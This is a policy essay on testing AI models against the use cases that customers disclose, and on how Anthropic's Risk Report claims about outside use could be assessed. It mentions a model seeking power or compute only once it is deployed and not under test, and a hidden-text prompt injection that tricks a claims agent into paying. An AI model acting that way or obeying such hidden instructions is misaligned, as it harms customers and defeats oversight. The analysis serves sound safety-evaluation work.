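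Some failures may never show up in the test. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* gives the example of a model that considers seizing more computing power or influence only once it is clearly in real use and has the access to do so. Testing a claims agent on invented claims with a mock payment tool would give the model no such opportunity, so the failure would not have even a small probability of appearing that the tester could measure.

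### What happens to the evidence after a fix

A provider that finds failures in disclosed use cases should fix them. After it does, good results on those use cases no longer show how well the model performs on others, even if the disclosed use cases were originally a random sample.

Suppose a model fails 0.3% of the time in both the 40 disclosed use cases and 960 others, and the provider adjusts it until it passes all 40 tests. If half of the failures came from weaknesses common to many customers and half from the details of a particular use case, the rate in the other 960 might fall to 0.15%. The provider would measure a rate of zero in its tests. If it treated the runs as independent, it would report an upper bound of 0.03%, a fifth of the true rate in the other 960.

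How many customers a fix helps depends on what it changes. If the insurer strips hidden text from its invoices, only the insurer benefits. Training the model to ignore instructions in attachments could help every customer, and OpenAI found that improvements on tests based on its own incidents carried over to real use. To check whether a fix has helped other customers, the provider has to test the model on use cases that weren't used to develop the fix.

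It could set aside ten of the 40 use cases for this purpose. It should divide the use cases by customer, because two claims from the same insurer share the same rules and software. Insurers that bought their claims software from the same supplier should probably go into the same group. The smaller sample raises the upper bound. With 250 clean runs on each of ten use cases and a correlation of 0.05, the bound is about 1.6%, four times the bound for 40 use cases.

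The held-out use cases also become less reliable as a test when they are reused. If the provider looks at the results, changes the model and tests again, it has started to fit the model to them. It could use each group for one release decision, move it to the development set, and recruit new customers for the next release. The provider also can't withhold a serious flaw to preserve the test. If testing reveals that anyone can trick a bank's agent into sending money, the provider has to tell the bank, help fix the problem, and find another use case.

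The same problem affects lists of dangers. The blogger thezvi argues in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic can't show its models are safe by listing eight ways they could cause a catastrophe and explaining how it deals with each one. On this view, the list would be strong evidence of safety only if it worked like a held-out test set, with dangers that Anthropic hadn't planned for. The criticism seems right if the list is used to rule out other dangers, but planning for the eight known ones is still useful.

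### Warning other customers

If white text in an invoice can trick the insurer's agent, it might also trick a bookkeeping agent at a builder's firm. The provider has good reason to warn other customers, but it learned of the problem from confidential material.

The provider could first try the hidden-text trick in a setup that contains nothing from the insurer, such as a mock bookkeeping agent with invented invoices. If the trick works there too, the provider can warn all its customers that the model may follow hidden instructions in attachments, and advise them to remove hidden text and check payments with ordinary software. The warning wouldn't need to mention insurance, dental bills or the 500-euro limit. If the trick works only in the insurer's harness, most other customers may not need a warning.

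The insurer should hear about the flaw first and have time to fix it. But other customers remain exposed during that time, so the contract should set a maximum delay before the provider warns them, and a shorter one if criminals are already exploiting the flaw. The contract should also let the provider share general lessons from the test, because an insurer worried about its reputation could otherwise block the warning.

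Leaving out the customer's name won't always hide its identity. If only one bank lets the model approve mortgages, a warning about mortgage approvals identifies that bank. The provider might then describe the weakness without mentioning mortgages, or contact the customers at risk privately. Fraudsters can also learn the attack from a detailed warning, so the provider should explain the defence and leave out the attack's exact wording.

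### What outside reviewers can check

Readers of a provider's risk assessment usually can't see the tests behind it. An outside reviewer may be able to see them, but the review's value depends on what the provider shares.

The evaluator METR has reviewed parts of Anthropic's 2026 Risk Reports with different levels of access. For the August report, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version when they wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. With this kind of access, a reviewer can find gaps in the reasoning but can't check whether a grader missed half the failures.

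METR had much more access when it reviewed the August section on using AI to automate research and development. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a private version of the report and extensive other data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but thought Anthropic's models might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Its review of the same section in February, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, was harsher and concluded that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported its claim that the risk was very low.

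For use-case tests, a reviewer would need to see the list of customers that the provider invited, the grading rules with their dates, and a random sample of transcripts that includes runs the grader passed. The customers would have to agree to this, and the insurer might insist that the reviewer see only rewritten claims. The provider could still redact confidential details from the published review. METR's terms for its August research review are a useful example, because they allowed METR to disclose whether Anthropic had made redactions and whether any findings depended heavily on the redacted information.

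### How use-case tests fit the EU code

The EU code's safety chapter is voluntary. Companies that sign it use it to comply with the AI Act's obligations for general-purpose models with *systemic risk*. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. The chapter's lead drafters wrote it assuming that only about 5 to 15 providers would have these obligations.

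Systemic risks are specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, so a model paying a dental bill twice almost certainly isn't one. Use-case tests would be more relevant if they showed, for example, that a model controlling important computer systems doesn't stop when told to.

For risks of that kind, the code gives providers reasons to learn about customers' uses. It recognises that a risk assessment should include the software into which customers may build the model, as far as the provider can reasonably foresee it. It also recognises the importance of cooperating with *downstream providers*, companies that build their own products on a model. This cooperation may include agreements to share information about risks while protecting sensitive material. The insurer and its provider would need to sign roughly this kind of agreement.

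Under Measure 1.2, signatories carry out a full assessment before they put a model on the market. They also run lighter evaluations at set points, which they can define, for example, by the model's access to users or tools. After release, they monitor the model as Measure 3.5 specifies and take account of serious incidents. Any of these can lead to a deeper assessment. A provider could use customers' disclosures to build tests before release and, after release, to learn which use cases have changed.

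Customers don't sign the code, so it can't make them disclose anything. The code also doesn't make results from a few volunteers representative of other customers. Use-case tests could support the provider's assessment of risks in the uses it tested, but the provider would need other evidence for the rest.

### Anthropic's claim about outside use

Anthropic's Risk Reports assess whether its models could cause a catastrophe. The August *Risk Report* (2026) covers the period up to 15 July and focuses on Claude Mythos 5 and Model 2, a model for internal use only. In Claim 5.4, Anthropic calls catastrophic harm from misaligned models used outside the company "unlikely compared with internal usage, and somewhat likely to be mitigated". It argues that outside use is probably smaller in volume and more conservative.

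Anthropic can check much of the claim about volume by comparing its billing records with its own staff's use. The claim is true of Model 2, which has no outside users. But volume is only a rough guide to risk, since one task in a government ministry may pose more risk than writing a million product descriptions.

"More conservative" is much harder to check. It depends on what customers let the model do and who reviews its work. Anthropic often can't see either, a problem it met when it studied tool calls. In its February 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic acknowledged that it knew less about exactly how other organisations used its models than about its own use. It expected those organisations to include major governments and, in some cases, other leading AI developers.

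Customers that are AI developers or major governments matter a lot to the argument because two of Anthropic's eight routes to catastrophe involve them. In one, a model undermines research at another developer, and in the other, it undermines decisions within a major government. These customers may also have some of the strictest confidentiality rules, which could leave Anthropic with the least information about the outside uses it finds most worrying.

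The claim may still be true, because an AI developer's own staff probably give a new model more freedom than a bank would. But it is about typical customers, and the greatest danger probably comes from the least cautious ones.

Anthropic also has better ways to catch problems inside the company. According to thezvi, one automated monitor covers most internal users' work in the most common agent harnesses when the model uses extended reasoning. Another checks a quarter of the potentially consequential actions in common coding harnesses. Researchers also read roughly 50 cases a week. For customers with zero data retention, Anthropic has to rely more on automated checks and on the customers themselves.

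Anthropic's recent record is a reason to leave a wide margin for error. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August the company raised its overall rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* adds that the filters were off for eleven months, and that Anthropic downgraded its February safety verdict. If the company can misjudge the safeguards on its own contractors' traffic, it could also misjudge those in a customer's software. The ratings are also hard to test because, as thezvi points out, "very low", "low" and "medium" don't seem to have strict definitions.

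Customers' disclosures could help Anthropic test Claim 5.4 before anyone writes a test case. Anthropic could ask a random sample of customers, including governments and AI developers, what the model can change without approval, who checks its work, and how quickly they could stop it. If 3 out of 100 let the model run unsupervised with access to critical systems, outside use would still be conservative on average, but Anthropic would know which three to ask for a use-case test.

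Finding no problems in tests of ordinary jobs would add little support for this claim. We can learn almost nothing about whether a model would undermine a rival's safety research from the fact that it never pays a bill twice when working as a claims agent.

### What a provider should publish

The published Anthropic and OpenAI safety tests closest to this method rely on material other than the use cases that customers disclose. The system card released with Claude Mythos 5.1 reports results on Anthropic's standard safety evaluations, which cover topics such as its usage policy, bias and the malicious use of agents. Anthropic also has outside experts help test how its models handle topics in that policy. OpenAI's Deployment Simulation replays real conversations, but only from consumers.

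The Mythos 5.1 card reports that the model gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. The safety instructions on Claude.ai improved its handling of harmful requests. Business customers that use the model through the API write their own instructions, so they may not get the same improvement and may need separate tests.

If a provider cites use-case tests in a risk assessment, it should start with how it found the customers. For example, it might report that it invited 100 customers at random, that 40 took part, and that the disclosed use cases make up 5% of its business traffic. It should also say how many of the use cases involve payments, medical records or other matters where errors could have serious consequences. A reader can then judge how much of the customer base the results leave out.

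A risk assessment should report the number of use cases separately from the number of runs, because "10,000 clean runs" sounds stronger than "40 use cases, none with a failure". If no run failed, it should give the upper bound on the failure rate for several assumed correlations. If the model failed, it should describe the types of failure and how bad they were. It should also publish the results of the human checks on the grader and say whether the simulated tools matched the real ones.

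The provider also needs to say which results came before a fix, which came after, and which use cases it held out. Suppose it found failures in 6 of the 30 development use cases, fixed them, and then found one failure in the 10 held-out use cases. Reporting all of this is much more informative than reporting that 39 of 40 use cases passed, and it would give the provider a reason to keep looking.

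Some details would have to stay private, so the provider could group customers under broad headings, such as "payments and refunds", and leave out any group small enough to identify a customer. An outside reviewer could check the withheld details and state whether they change the conclusion. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) already has sections on what Risk Reports contain, what the company may redact and how external review works, so a provider with similar rules could add use-case results to its existing reports.
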